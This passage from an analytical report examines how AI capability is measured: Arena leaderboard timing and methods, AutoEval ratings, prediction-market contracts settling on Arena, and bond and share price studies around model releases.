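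| Model | Released in 2026 | Joined the text list | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 6 February | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 19 February | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 5 March | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 27 April | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 6 June | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 10 June | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 31 July | 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 11 September | 8 |

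Four other Anthropic models from the same period also joined quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1 each took one day, and Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each took three. For all except Opus 4.7, the release date is the date Amazon recorded for when it began offering the model. The median for all twelve models is two days, compared with 15 days for METR's time horizons.

A model that joins the leaderboard on its release day has almost certainly collected most of its votes beforehand, under a code name. Its first rating is therefore available at launch but slightly out of date, because it is based on the version that visitors tried before then.

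The two longest waits for OpenAI models were eight days for Astra and 22 days for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of Astra's wait was for general release, because OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised wider access "in the coming days". Sol's 22 days in the table are counted from general availability, which followed a 13-day limited preview. The preview began on 26 June, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Lack of access does not explain the 22 days, because Arena had Sol on its coding list by 10 July, running in OpenAI's own Codex harness, and on its agent list by 13 July. The changelog does not explain why Sol took another 18 days to appear on the text list. Until then, anyone following only that list would have thought that Arena had not tested the model.

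### Claude Fable 5's withdrawal

Fable 5 went straight to first place on the text and coding lists. Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks benchmark records, reported a text score of 1,510, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking, and a coding score of 1,665, 98 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking. On 12 June, three days after launch, Anthropic suspended the model under a US export-control order. It returned on 1 July with a stronger safety classifier (a filter that checks requests), which redirected some borderline requests, according to Valletta Software's *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* (2026).

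The model was available for only three days, and Arena's policy requires 30. The changelog records no removal, but Arena logs retired models elsewhere, so the changelog alone doesn't show whether Arena applied the rule. On 15 June, Arena added the model to the search list, so readers could see a new rating for a model that was offline.

On 12 July Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on its coding, vision, document and search lists, using only votes cast on or after 1 July. The changelog doesn't give the reason for the changes or their size. The new classifier is the most likely reason. Bradley–Terry assumes that a model stays the same, but visitors who sent borderline requests in July might not have received the answers Fable 5 would have given in June. Dropping the earlier votes also widened the margins of error, at least for a while.

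Arena did not list the text scores among those it recalculated, so the text rating apparently still combines votes from before and after the withdrawal. It had fallen from 1,510 to 1,504 by 22 November. That fall is too small to attribute to the classifier, since first ratings often have margins of error several times that size.

### AutoEval: a rating before the votes

AutoEval scores shorten the wait by using a reward model to predict the votes. Arena trained it on millions of past comparisons. It reads a request and one answer and produces a single number, and training pushes the numbers for preferred answers above those for rejected ones. Rating a new model takes four steps:

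1. Arena takes real requests from its site, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. The new model answers the same requests.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula converts the difference into a probability. If the new answer scores 2.0 and the old one 1.5, for example, the new model receives 62% of a vote and its opponent 38%.
4. Arena combines these partial votes with human votes on the other models and fits the ratings in the usual way.

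The process takes less than an hour, and Arena updates the score once enough people have voted.

To check the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and rated all the models released after that date. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes, where 1 is a perfect match. Most AutoEval scores fell well within the margins of error of the human ones. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

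The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors among the top models barely lower it. If AutoEval ranked 40 models but swapped the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the rank correlation would still be 0.996. It would be the same if AutoEval reversed the top five and ranked the other 35 perfectly. The head-to-head results are more informative, but they are strongest for gaps above 10 points, and every gap between neighbours in November's top fifteen was smaller than that. AutoEval can quickly show that a new model belongs near the top, but it is much less able to show that the model is first.

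It is unclear whether a reward model trained on past preferences can detect a new kind of ability. Arena's test is some evidence that it can judge new models, since the models in the test were not in its training data. But most new models are modest improvements on old ones, and 40 successes with those are weak evidence of how it would judge a rare model that does something different. Arena lists changing tastes and increasingly subtle differences between leading models among the difficulties of training the reward model.

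AutoEval is also limited to the kinds of requests that earlier visitors made. If a new model can carry out a week-long research project, AutoEval will reflect this ability only if those visitors asked for something similar. Human visitors can start asking for such projects once they hear that a model can handle them. The reward model is also likely to repeat mistakes that voters share, because it is meant to predict their votes. If people can't tell a correct proof from a plausible wrong one, a judge that predicts their votes perfectly will reward both equally. Votes collected after release can correct AutoEval where it misjudges what people like, but not where it repeats the voters' own mistakes.

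### How ratings move when the model doesn't

Arena changes its methods fairly often, and some changes reorder the list. Style control had a large effect when LMSYS introduced it. The method adds terms for an answer's length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + γ × style difference

For length, the style difference is (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length), rescaled so that different features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes the difference between 40 and 20 tokens large and the difference between 520 and 500 tokens small. The calculation uses the same votes to estimate both the models' strengths and γ, the effect of style.

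LMSYS's *Does style matter?* found that length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If these measures were rescaled by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained the equivalent of about 43 rating points. That is more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. With style control, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

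Adjusting the ranking for length may remove some real merit, because working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more accurate. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality. In August 2025 Arena left style control off by default on its search list, because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

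In a second change, on 12 May 2026, Arena began to count votes from its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model. It had been interrupting 10% of these chats to show answers from two randomly chosen models and ask for a vote. Over the following month, it also added the votes it had collected this way since March. The extra votes narrow the margins of error, but they also change what the rating measures, because requests in these chats tend to be longer and harder and more often involve coding.

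In the new votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Someone who had been talking to one Claude model was, on average, slightly more likely to vote for another. Arena handled both biases in the same way as style, by adding a term for each to the calculation. It also added older votes, so a model's score for the spring could change weeks after the spring had ended.

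A model's score can change when Arena redefines what it measures. Until October 2026, one component score in Arena's agent rankings measured how quickly a model recovered from command-line errors, so a model that made no errors got no credit. Arena now counts errors per command instead, and many models' scores have shifted. Arena has published the full history of its lists, including versions of the text list with and without style control, so researchers can check whether a model's movement coincided with a change of method. The company also released the ranking code when it was called LMArena.

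### Why did Claude Opus 4.6 stay first for so long?

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. On 8 April, its two versions held first and second place on the text list, according to MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was third and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High was sixth, although both were newer. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed over the next two months, but the model that Fable 5 displaced in June was still Opus 4.6 Thinking, the reasoning version.

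Most of the newcomers did not overtake Opus 4.6 as their votes accumulated, as they should have if Arena had only been slow to measure them. In November, nine months after its release, the stronger version of Opus 4.6 was still seventh with 1,503 points. Opus 4.7 had 1,501, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were outside the top fifteen. Fable 5 led Opus 4.6 by one point, 1,506 to 1,505, in Arena's scores from around early September, and after more votes it still led by one point in November. A one-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.14%, and confirming it would take about 460,000 votes between the two models.

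Another possibility is that Opus 4.6 really was among the best models for much of that time, and benchmarks support this for February to mid-April. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* described GPT-5.4 as having overtaken Claude, but Epoch AI's capability index puts Opus 4.6 at 155.6, GPT-5.4 at 156.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155.1. These differences are much smaller than the margins of error, so Arena's list of 8 April was consistent with the benchmarks.

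Epoch's index and Arena ratings diverged afterwards. GPT-5.5 scored 158.6 on the index and Opus 4.8 scored 158.3, but neither took first place on Arena. Fable 5 scored 161.0, which is 5.4 points above Opus 4.6. That gap equals nearly five months of progress at the index's recent pace, but Arena voters could barely tell the two models apart in chat.

One would expect that if most requests are too easy to separate the best models. Arena describes its text list as a ranking for "everyday chat", and in November 2025 it classified only 5.5% of requests as expert-level. Suppose a new model beats Opus 4.6 on 70% of expert requests (equivalent to a 147-point lead) and ties with it on everything else. Its overall win rate would be 51.1%, a lead of about eight points. If users slightly disliked its tone on the other 94.5% of requests, that could cancel out the lead.

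Arena's own figures for harder work support this. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth on the text list, one point below the nine-month-old Opus 4.6. The same day, it led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points. GPT-6.2 Astra was sixth on the coding index, while no OpenAI model was in the text list's top fifteen. The coding index uses agents' work sessions instead of votes between two answers, so its points are not directly comparable with those on the text list. It also combines several measures, and on task completion alone Fable 5.2 came second to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even so, with such a large lead on coding work, Fable 5.2 is clearly better at something that the text rating hardly measures.

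Safety filters may explain part of the result, since a model that diverts or declines a request will usually lose the vote. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Fable 5 reached only 1,510 on the text list before its stronger classifier existed, and several models from other companies also failed to pass Opus 4.6 that spring. Voters' preferences better explain the results in the months after April. Arena measured Fable 5 within a day, but after five more months of voting, the text rating still does not reflect the model's advantage on harder tasks.

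## What do prediction markets on the best AI model measure?

Polymarket and Kalshi both run monthly contracts on the "best" or "top" AI model and settle them on Arena's text list. The price is therefore a forecast of an arena rating, and it leaves out whatever the rating doesn't measure. For example, two GPT-6.2 models joined Arena's Coding Index on 19 November 2026, but DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) noted that this had no bearing on the contracts.

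### What the contracts pay on

Kalshi's monthly contract names a single model. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules, the contract pays if that model is first by "Rank (UB)" at 10 am Eastern time on the chosen date. Rank (UB) is the best rank in a model's rank spread on Arena. Several models can hold rank 1 at once, so Kalshi breaks ties by the higher score, then by the number of votes, then by the earlier release. Kalshi ignores any correction Arena makes after the contract expires.

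Polymarket's main contract names a company and settles at noon. In August 2025 it paid on the highest score, and a tie went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet, according to the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*. DeFi Rate reports that by December 2026 Polymarket was using rank first, then the unrounded score, then alphabetical order. Polymarket also excludes models marked AutoEval, so if a company releases a model on the last day of a month, the contract can pay on an older model even when Arena's provisional score puts the new one first.

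Both venues use the list with style control off, although Arena's default list has it on. A model can therefore win partly because its answers are long or heavily formatted. Polymarket has also run a version on the default list, but it attracted far less trading. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?* records $924,000 in trading on that version in November 2025, compared with $7.5 million on the main contract.

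Ties matter more than they might seem to. Suppose one model has 1,471 points and another 1,462, each with a margin of ±6. The margins overlap, so both have a Rank (UB) of 1. Contracts with similar titles would treat this tie in different ways:

| Contract | Ranking used | If two models tie for first |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, top model on a date | Rank (UB) | The higher score wins |
| Polymarket, best company, August 2025 | Score | No tie here, because the scores differ |
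| Best AI at the end of 2025, on Robinhood | Rank (UB) | Every outcome loses |
| Kalshi, top-ranked on any day before a date | Rank (UB) | The tie does not count as first place |
| Polymarket, first place at any time in 2025 | Score | A tied score would count as first place |

The third row comes from Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, the fourth from Kalshi's *TOPAI* and the fifth from Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*. These rules can affect prices. On 28 August 2025, Google had a 58% chance of finishing the year first on Kalshi and 66% on Polymarket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025). Kalshi's contract paid nothing in a tie. An 8% chance that Google would finish with the highest score but tie on rank would explain the whole difference, even if traders on both markets agreed about the models.

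Some contracts settle on model ratings, but their titles suggest that traders are forecasting capability. Kalshi's *OAIGOOGLE* (2024) was on the "difference in capability" between the best OpenAI and Google models, measured in Elo points. Robinhood's *AI capability growth this year?* paid if any model reached an Arena score of 1,500, 1,550 or 1,600.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, reported the launch at 1 pm Eastern. Polymarket prices had implied a 75% chance of a release by 10 August, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*.

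Traders also expected GPT-5 to take first place. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists a trader who bet against OpenAI at an average price of 26.8 cents, which puts OpenAI's chance at about 73%. The purchase is undated, but a chance that high fits best with the days before the launch or the first hours after it. The 73% depended both on whether Arena would rate GPT-5 by the end of the month and on whether GPT-5 would rank first. If traders were 95% sure that Arena would rate it in time, they gave it about a 77% chance of leading once rated.

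After its launch, GPT-5 led Arena's default list. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, called it "a clear #1", though not by a stunning margin, and Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, described a slight lead over Google's Gemini. But the contract would settle on the list with style control off, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,471 points and GPT-5 had 1,462.

Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, describes how day trader Foster McCoy noticed that other traders were misreading the ranking because they were looking at the wrong list. McCoy bet $4,500 on Gemini, waited for others to reach the same view, and made $10,000 within a few hours. If the $10,000 was profit, Gemini's price more than tripled in that time, and McCoy must have paid 31 cents or less per contract, since a contract is never worth more than a dollar. People who discussed the published chart at the time read Google's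 rise as roughly 25% to 80%, which is also slightly more than a tripling.

Google's odds did not go straight to 100% because more than three weeks remained before the deadline. A nine-point lead gives about an 80% chance of winning if the change in the gap over that time has a standard deviation of around 11 points. Gemini was still slightly ahead on 28 August, according to PYMNTS, and three days later Kalshi's contract settled in favour of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Polymarket's in favour of Google.

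Only part of this price movement reflected news about capability. Mowshowitz argues that everyone had expected GPT-5 to lead despite the contract's settings, so the fall in OpenAI's price showed that the model had fallen short of expectations. A model that voters thought far better than Gemini would indeed have led both lists, and GPT-5 was not that far ahead. But McCoy's trade suggests that many traders had overlooked the settings. GPT-5's position was already public when McCoy bought, so much of the later rise in Google's price came from traders belatedly taking the rules into account.

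OpenAI's price would probably have risen that afternoon if the contract had used the default list. The model and the votes would have been the same, so the direction of the move depended on a setting on Arena's website. The surprise in the rating itself was also small. Suppose that before the launch, traders expected GPT-5 to score 20 points above Gemini, with a standard deviation of 30. That implies about a 75% chance of leading. GPT-5 actually scored nine points below Gemini, which means it would win 48.7% of their contests, compared with 52.9% under the assumed forecast. That difference of about four percentage points cut OpenAI's chance of first place by more than half.

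GPT-5 did better on other tests. Mowshowitz notes that it set a record of 24.8% on FrontierMath and had a much larger lead on Arena's web development list. OpenAI's price fell mostly because of the rating and the rules, so the fall is poor evidence that GPT-5 was less capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Fifteen months of settlements

DeFi Rate has compiled the monthly results and volumes from the two venues' own data feeds:

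| Month | Polymarket winner | Volume ($ million) | Kalshi winner | Volume ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | 7.50 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 |
| September 2025 | Google | 2.92 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 |
| October 2025 | Google | 4.66 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 |
| November 2025 | Google | 7.48 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 |
| December 2025 | Google | 36.33 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 |
| January 2026 | Google | 28.97 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54 |
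| February 2026 | Anthropic | 22.46 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.23 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | 16.22 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.56 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | 21.09 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 1.41 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 11.88 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.90 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 22.32 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.06 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | 8.23 | None of those listed | 1.69 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | 3.27 | Claude Opus 5 Max | 0.16 |
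| September 2026 | Anthropic | 4.24 | None of those listed | 0.25 |
| October 2026 | Google | 4.24 | None of those listed | 0.10 |

On November 24, 2026, when Google models held the top three places, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of having the best AI model that month. By then, the two venues had drawn a total of about $1.95 million for the month.

The venues never paid out on different companies, but in July, September and October 2026 every model that Kalshi had listed lost. Kalshi lists models in advance and may leave out some that could win. In October it listed three, and Google won on Polymarket with a model that Kalshi had not listed. The sum of Kalshi's prices for Claude models therefore does not give Anthropic's chance of winning, because it leaves out any Claude model that Kalshi hasn't listed.

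Kalshi's contract settled for the older Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking on 30 June, although Claude Fable 5 had reached first place on Arena's text list on 10 June. A Polymarket contract for 13 June, the day after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under the export-control order, also had Opus 4.6 Thinking at 100%, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. Either Fable 5 did not lead with style control off, or Arena had taken it off the list, in which case Opus 4.6 Thinking counted as the best model because of the government order.

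The August 2025 results and the total trading volume of $7.5 million match the Polymarket data that Accrue republishes. Volumes for single contracts are less consistent. Accrue reports $1.3 million in trading on Google's August contract, whereas Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31?* gives $2 million.

Polymarket's contracts drew about $202 million over the fifteen months and Kalshi's about $12 million. The second figure understates Kalshi's total because the table covers only its contracts on named models. By late August 2025, Kalshi's separate contract on the best AI at the end of that year had already drawn $8.1 million, according to PYMNTS, while its contract on named models for the same date drew $471,000 in total. Polymarket's volume for October 2026 was 88% below its peak in December 2025.

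### Were the prices well calibrated?

A market is well calibrated if the outcomes it prices at 70% happen about 70% of the time. A proper test would record every price a fixed time before settlement, say 30 days, and compare the prices with the results. A rougher check uses the prices in the table, which reporters and traders happened to record. The first entry is the undated bet against OpenAI, and the two from December 2025 come from The Deep View's *Prediction markets* (2025).

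| Price recorded | Settled | Favourite | Polymarket price | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 7 August 2025 | End of August 2025 | OpenAI | 73% | Google |
| 28 August 2025 | End of December 2025 | Google | 66% | Google |
| December 2025 | End of March 2026 | Google | 74% | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | End of June 2026 | Google | 65% | Anthropic |
| 13 October 2026 | End of October 2026 | Google | 70% | Google |

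If the prices were well calibrated, the favourite would be expected to win in about 3.5 of the five forecasts, but it won in two. The average squared error is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But five forecasts are far too few to conclude that the market forecasts poorly. If each favourite had a 70% chance and the outcomes were independent, two wins or fewer would happen about 16% of the time. The outcomes were not independent either, since Google lost in both March and June to the same long run by Claude Opus 4.6. Reporters may also be more likely to mention some prices than others.

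Polymarket's winner was the same as the previous month's in 12 of 14 cases (86%), so a forecaster who always named the current leader would have done well without knowing anything about AI. Over three months, the same rule was right in 8 of 12 cases (67%). In December 2025, traders gave Google a 74% chance of winning at the end of March. Google lost, but the price looks reasonable because it was not far from 67%. The 86% and 67% figures rest on very few events, though, because the lead changed hands only twice in the whole period.

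The record on best-model contracts is too short to support a Kalshi spokesperson's claim to PYMNTS that the company's markets are "extremely efficient" and a "source of truth" about events including AI progress. The month-ahead prices needed to test this claim cover at most a handful of changes in the lead.

### What the markets add

Arena's list records how released models have done so far. The price of a contract that settles in the future also depends on models that are still unreleased, so it can reflect rumours and expected launch dates before any public score exists. In early August 2025, OpenAI was the favourite largely because of a model that the public couldn't yet use. Traders correctly predicted when it would launch but misjudged its rating.

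The best evidence that these markets anticipate events comes from bets on release dates. A company's staff already know these dates, which makes them easier to forecast than ratings and also easier to exploit. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts together made over $13,000 betting on GPT-5.2's release date.

Prices can respond to a new listing within seconds, because anyone watching Arena can trade at once. How quickly they reach the right level depends on how many of those people understand the contract. McCoy profited because the correction took hours. That is still much faster than the 15 days METR typically needs to publish a time horizon. A policymaker who wants early warning of a major model release could get it from a release-date contract.

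Contracts at different score thresholds can also provide more information than a forecast of the winner. Polymarket has offered contracts on whether a company's next model will enter Arena's list at 1,450 or more, 1,470 or more, and so on. If the first costs 80 cents and the second 50 cents, traders put the chance of a score from 1,450 to 1,469 at 30%. With enough thresholds, the prices describe the full range of scores traders expect. This works only if the prices are consistent with one another, which isn't always the case.

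### Thin trading and impossible prices

In May 2026, Polymarket's *Next OpenAI Model* showed a 78% chance that OpenAI's next model would enter the list with a score of at least 1,450, and an 85% chance of at least 1,470. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because every score of at least 1,470 is also at least 1,450.

At those prices, a trader could buy "yes" on 1,450 for 78 cents and "no" on 1,470 for 15 cents, or 93 cents for the pair. A score below 1,450 pays a dollar on the second contract, a score of 1,470 or more pays a dollar on the first, and a score in between pays on both. The trader therefore makes at least 7 cents whatever happens. If traders could buy at the displayed prices, they would have done this until the opportunity disappeared. They probably couldn't, because the displayed price is usually a midpoint, and when the best offers to buy and to sell are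 far apart, the pair may cost more than a dollar. Each contract had drawn only about $25,000 in total.

A market on xAI taking first place by the end of 2026 is an extreme case. In early May, Orrery's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* put the price at 51 cents, up 26 points in a day, with an 84-cent gap between the best offers to buy and sell and no recent trades. If 51 cents was the midpoint, those offers were 9 and 93 cents. Traders' actual estimate could have been almost anywhere in between, and one person could have caused the 26-point jump by withdrawing an offer.

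New markets have the same problem. Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* shows that when a market on individual models opened for August 2026, the prices of its four outcomes added up to 149% and nobody had traded any of them. Later that month the prices summed to about 102%, but the leading candidates were "claude-opus-5-high" at 53% and "claude-opus-5-max" at 45%. These appear to be the same model set to reason for different lengths of time before answering. Kalshi's contract for that date resolved to "claude-opus-5-max". Traders gave the two settings nearly equal chances of being the one voters preferred, and a win for either would have given no information about which company had the most capable model.

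Very low prices are unreliable for a different reason. Kalshi's contracts trade in whole cents and can't fall below one cent, so an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance still looks like 1%. In early August 2026, Robinhood's *Best AI this week* had Claude at 98 cents and four other brands, including Gemini and ChatGPT, at one cent each, but those four didn't necessarily have equal chances.

Commentators can read too much into small trades. Value the Markets' *Analysis of Google's Gemini API Updates and Market Implications* took a four-point move in a Google contract, from about April 2026, as a sign that investors were committing with confidence. But the same article says that people had traded $11 that day and that $60 was enough to move the price five points, so one person could have caused a larger move with $60.

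Prices in big contracts are much harder to distort for long than prices in small ones, because anyone who pushes them away from a sensible estimate gives thousands of other traders a chance to profit. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* records 12,396 traders and $6 million in the Google contract alone. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) argues that markets become more accurate as more people bet, but adds that about 90% of Kalshi's volume comes from sport, which leaves only about 10% for AI and every other subject.

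A rule that relied on one of these prices would need a minimum for how much money stood behind it. A sensible measure would be the amount needed to move the price by five points, averaged over several days, since total volume is a poor guide to who is willing to trade now.

### Contracts with other resolution sources

Kalshi's LiveBench contract uses benchmark scores rather than Arena votes. Under Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* rules, it pays on the company whose model has the highest LiveBench coding average at 10 am Eastern on the chosen date. If two companies tie, each "yes" contract on them pays 50 cents. This is better than breaking the tie alphabetically, because neither company is ahead.

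The score depends on whether the code is right, so tone and formatting matter much less. But a price on this contract is a forecast of results on only one set of coding tasks, and it also depends on which models LiveBench has tested by the deadline and whether it has changed its questions. The best companies' scores were about two points apart in August 2026, so a modest change in the questions could alter the result. As with the Arena contracts, Kalshi disregards later revisions, so the payout would not change if LiveBench found a month later that the winner had been trained on the answers.

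Replacing LiveBench with a broader measure would help only if the measure were up to date. If a contract had paid out based on the longest time horizon in METR's log at the end of 2025, it would have settled without two of the newest leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Both were out by then, but METR didn't add them until February 2026. The contract's price in December would have partly reflected traders' forecasts of when METR would add new models.

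A contract on capability itself would need a purpose-built test. Someone would have to choose a wide range of tasks, and that choice would define "capability". The tasks would have to be new, so that no model could have trained on them, and the tester would need to run every eligible model by the settlement date with a good harness and enough compute. Traders would need to know these conditions in advance. Otherwise the result could depend on the choice of harness, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score did.

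Paying according to the size of the lead would also help, because a winner-takes-all contract pays a dollar or nothing even when the difference is tiny. In the illustration for August 2025, a contract that paid one cent for each percentage point of GPT-5's win rate against Gemini would have fallen from about 53 cents to 49, while OpenAI's chance of first place fell by more than half. Readers would have correctly concluded from the win-rate contract's price that GPT-5 was slightly less popular than expected.

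Such a test would be expensive to run every month, and hand-graded work like Epoch's is hard to scale to enough tasks for a precise result. The test would also cover only the most capable public models unless developers gave the tester access to unreleased ones.

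## What do share prices and usage figures say about capability?

Unlike prediction-market contracts on AI models, which settle on a published rating, share prices have no settlement. They reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so a new AI capability affects them only once investors notice it and decide what it means for profits, which can take weeks.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. The technical report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, far less than American rivals had spent on comparable models. Investors in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, hardly reacted at first, and its shares closed at a record high on 6 January. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, reducing the company's value by about $589 billion,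 according to Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported steep falls at other chip companies, including Broadcom and TSMC.

By then V3 had been public for 32 days and R1 for seven. Nvidia's share price had moved constantly during trading hours, but for most of that time it barely reflected what DeepSeek had published. Some of the delay was reasonable. The $5.6 million figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, and outsiders needed time to try the models. The popularity of DeepSeek's app, which reached the top of Apple's US download chart just before the fall, was also new information. But anyone who read the V3 report in December could have known that DeepSeek had trained a strong model cheaply.

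Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the next day, and by 20 February they were within about 2% of their price before the fall. They dropped again that spring, partly because of US tariffs, and did not set a new record until 25 June. Investors had disagreed about what cheap training meant for Nvidia. Developers might need fewer chips, or cheaper AI might attract so many users that developers would need more. No benchmark could settle that question. Investors could change their minds about it without changing their opinion of the models, so the recovery doesn't mean that they had come to think less of DeepSeek's.

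### Bonds and shares around model releases

An event study compares price movements around a set of dates with movements at other times, so that unrelated news should largely cancel out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds because their payments are fixed, so a change in price mostly reflects how investors value future money, whereas a share price also depends on expected profits.

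Long-term bond yields (the annual return a buyer receives) fell around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi measured yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates. They also corrected for having tested many bonds. For a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, the probability of a movement this large occurring by chance was about 4%. For 30 days either side, it was 13%, which is too high to count as statistically significant.

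Splitting the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a site where people predict when general AI will arrive, made the pattern clearer. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases when the median predicted date moved closer (p = 0.007 in the shorter window). Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

The 30 dates provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because their windows overlap. Each window covers 61 trading days, 30 on either side of the date, so together they add up to about 1,800 days in a period of only about 800. More than two windows overlap on a typical day, and the calculation has to assume that their effects add together. GPT-4 and the first Claude also came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing any one date left the results similar, but removing certain groups of two or three made them statistically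 insignificant.

The timing is also puzzling, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release. Some outsiders get early access, but METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 only seven days ahead. Rumours may explain why yields fell earlier than that, or the fall may have another cause.

Economists normally expect good news about AI to raise yields, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release instead lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Thirty such releases would lower it by nearly 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that investors expected so large a drop while they were paying record prices for AI companies.

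Other explanations don't require pessimism about growth. AI gains may go mainly to shareholders, so the households that buy safe bonds expect less. Wealthy people may save much of what they gain, which increases demand for bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions the pessimistic reading. Kung's related research suggests that AI could make government debt safer by improving the government's finances. The bond data can't distinguish between these explanations.

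*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 releases. Yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, leaving almost no overall effect. Andrews and Farboodi's results changed little when they added Meta and DeepSeek, which both released open models in that period, so the difference between open and closed releases may depend on which open models a study includes.

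Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between how yields responded to models with high and low Arena scores, or to models near the frontier and far behind it. If yields tracked capability, the best models should have moved them most. Arena scores are a narrow measure, and 47 releases may be too few to reveal a modest difference, but for now there is little reason to infer a model's capability from bond yields.

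The results for shares were mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response in Nvidia's shares or in the S&P 500 index of large US companies. But the study could easily have missed a response of a few per cent in Nvidia, because its share price is volatile. If the shares typically move 3% a day, chance alone would move them by about 23% over 61 days, and averaging 30 separate windows would only reduce that to about 4%.

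Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each US company's shares had moved with growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks. They compared the most and least exposed fifths of companies by this measure around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over the five trading days after a release, the most exposed group gained 1.7% more than the least exposed. Adjusting for standard influences on share returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant.

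This measure of exposure does not identify AI companies. Retailers had the highest average, high-technology companies averaged close to zero, and the chipmaker AMD was among the most negative. Thirteen weekly figures are also very few for estimating one company's exposure. Even with a perfect estimate, a more basic problem would remain, because share prices respond to surprises. They can rise after the release of a mediocre model if investors expected a worse one, and may not move after the release of an excellent model that everyone expected.

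### The software selloff of February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell software and data for such work fell sharply. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) gave these figures:

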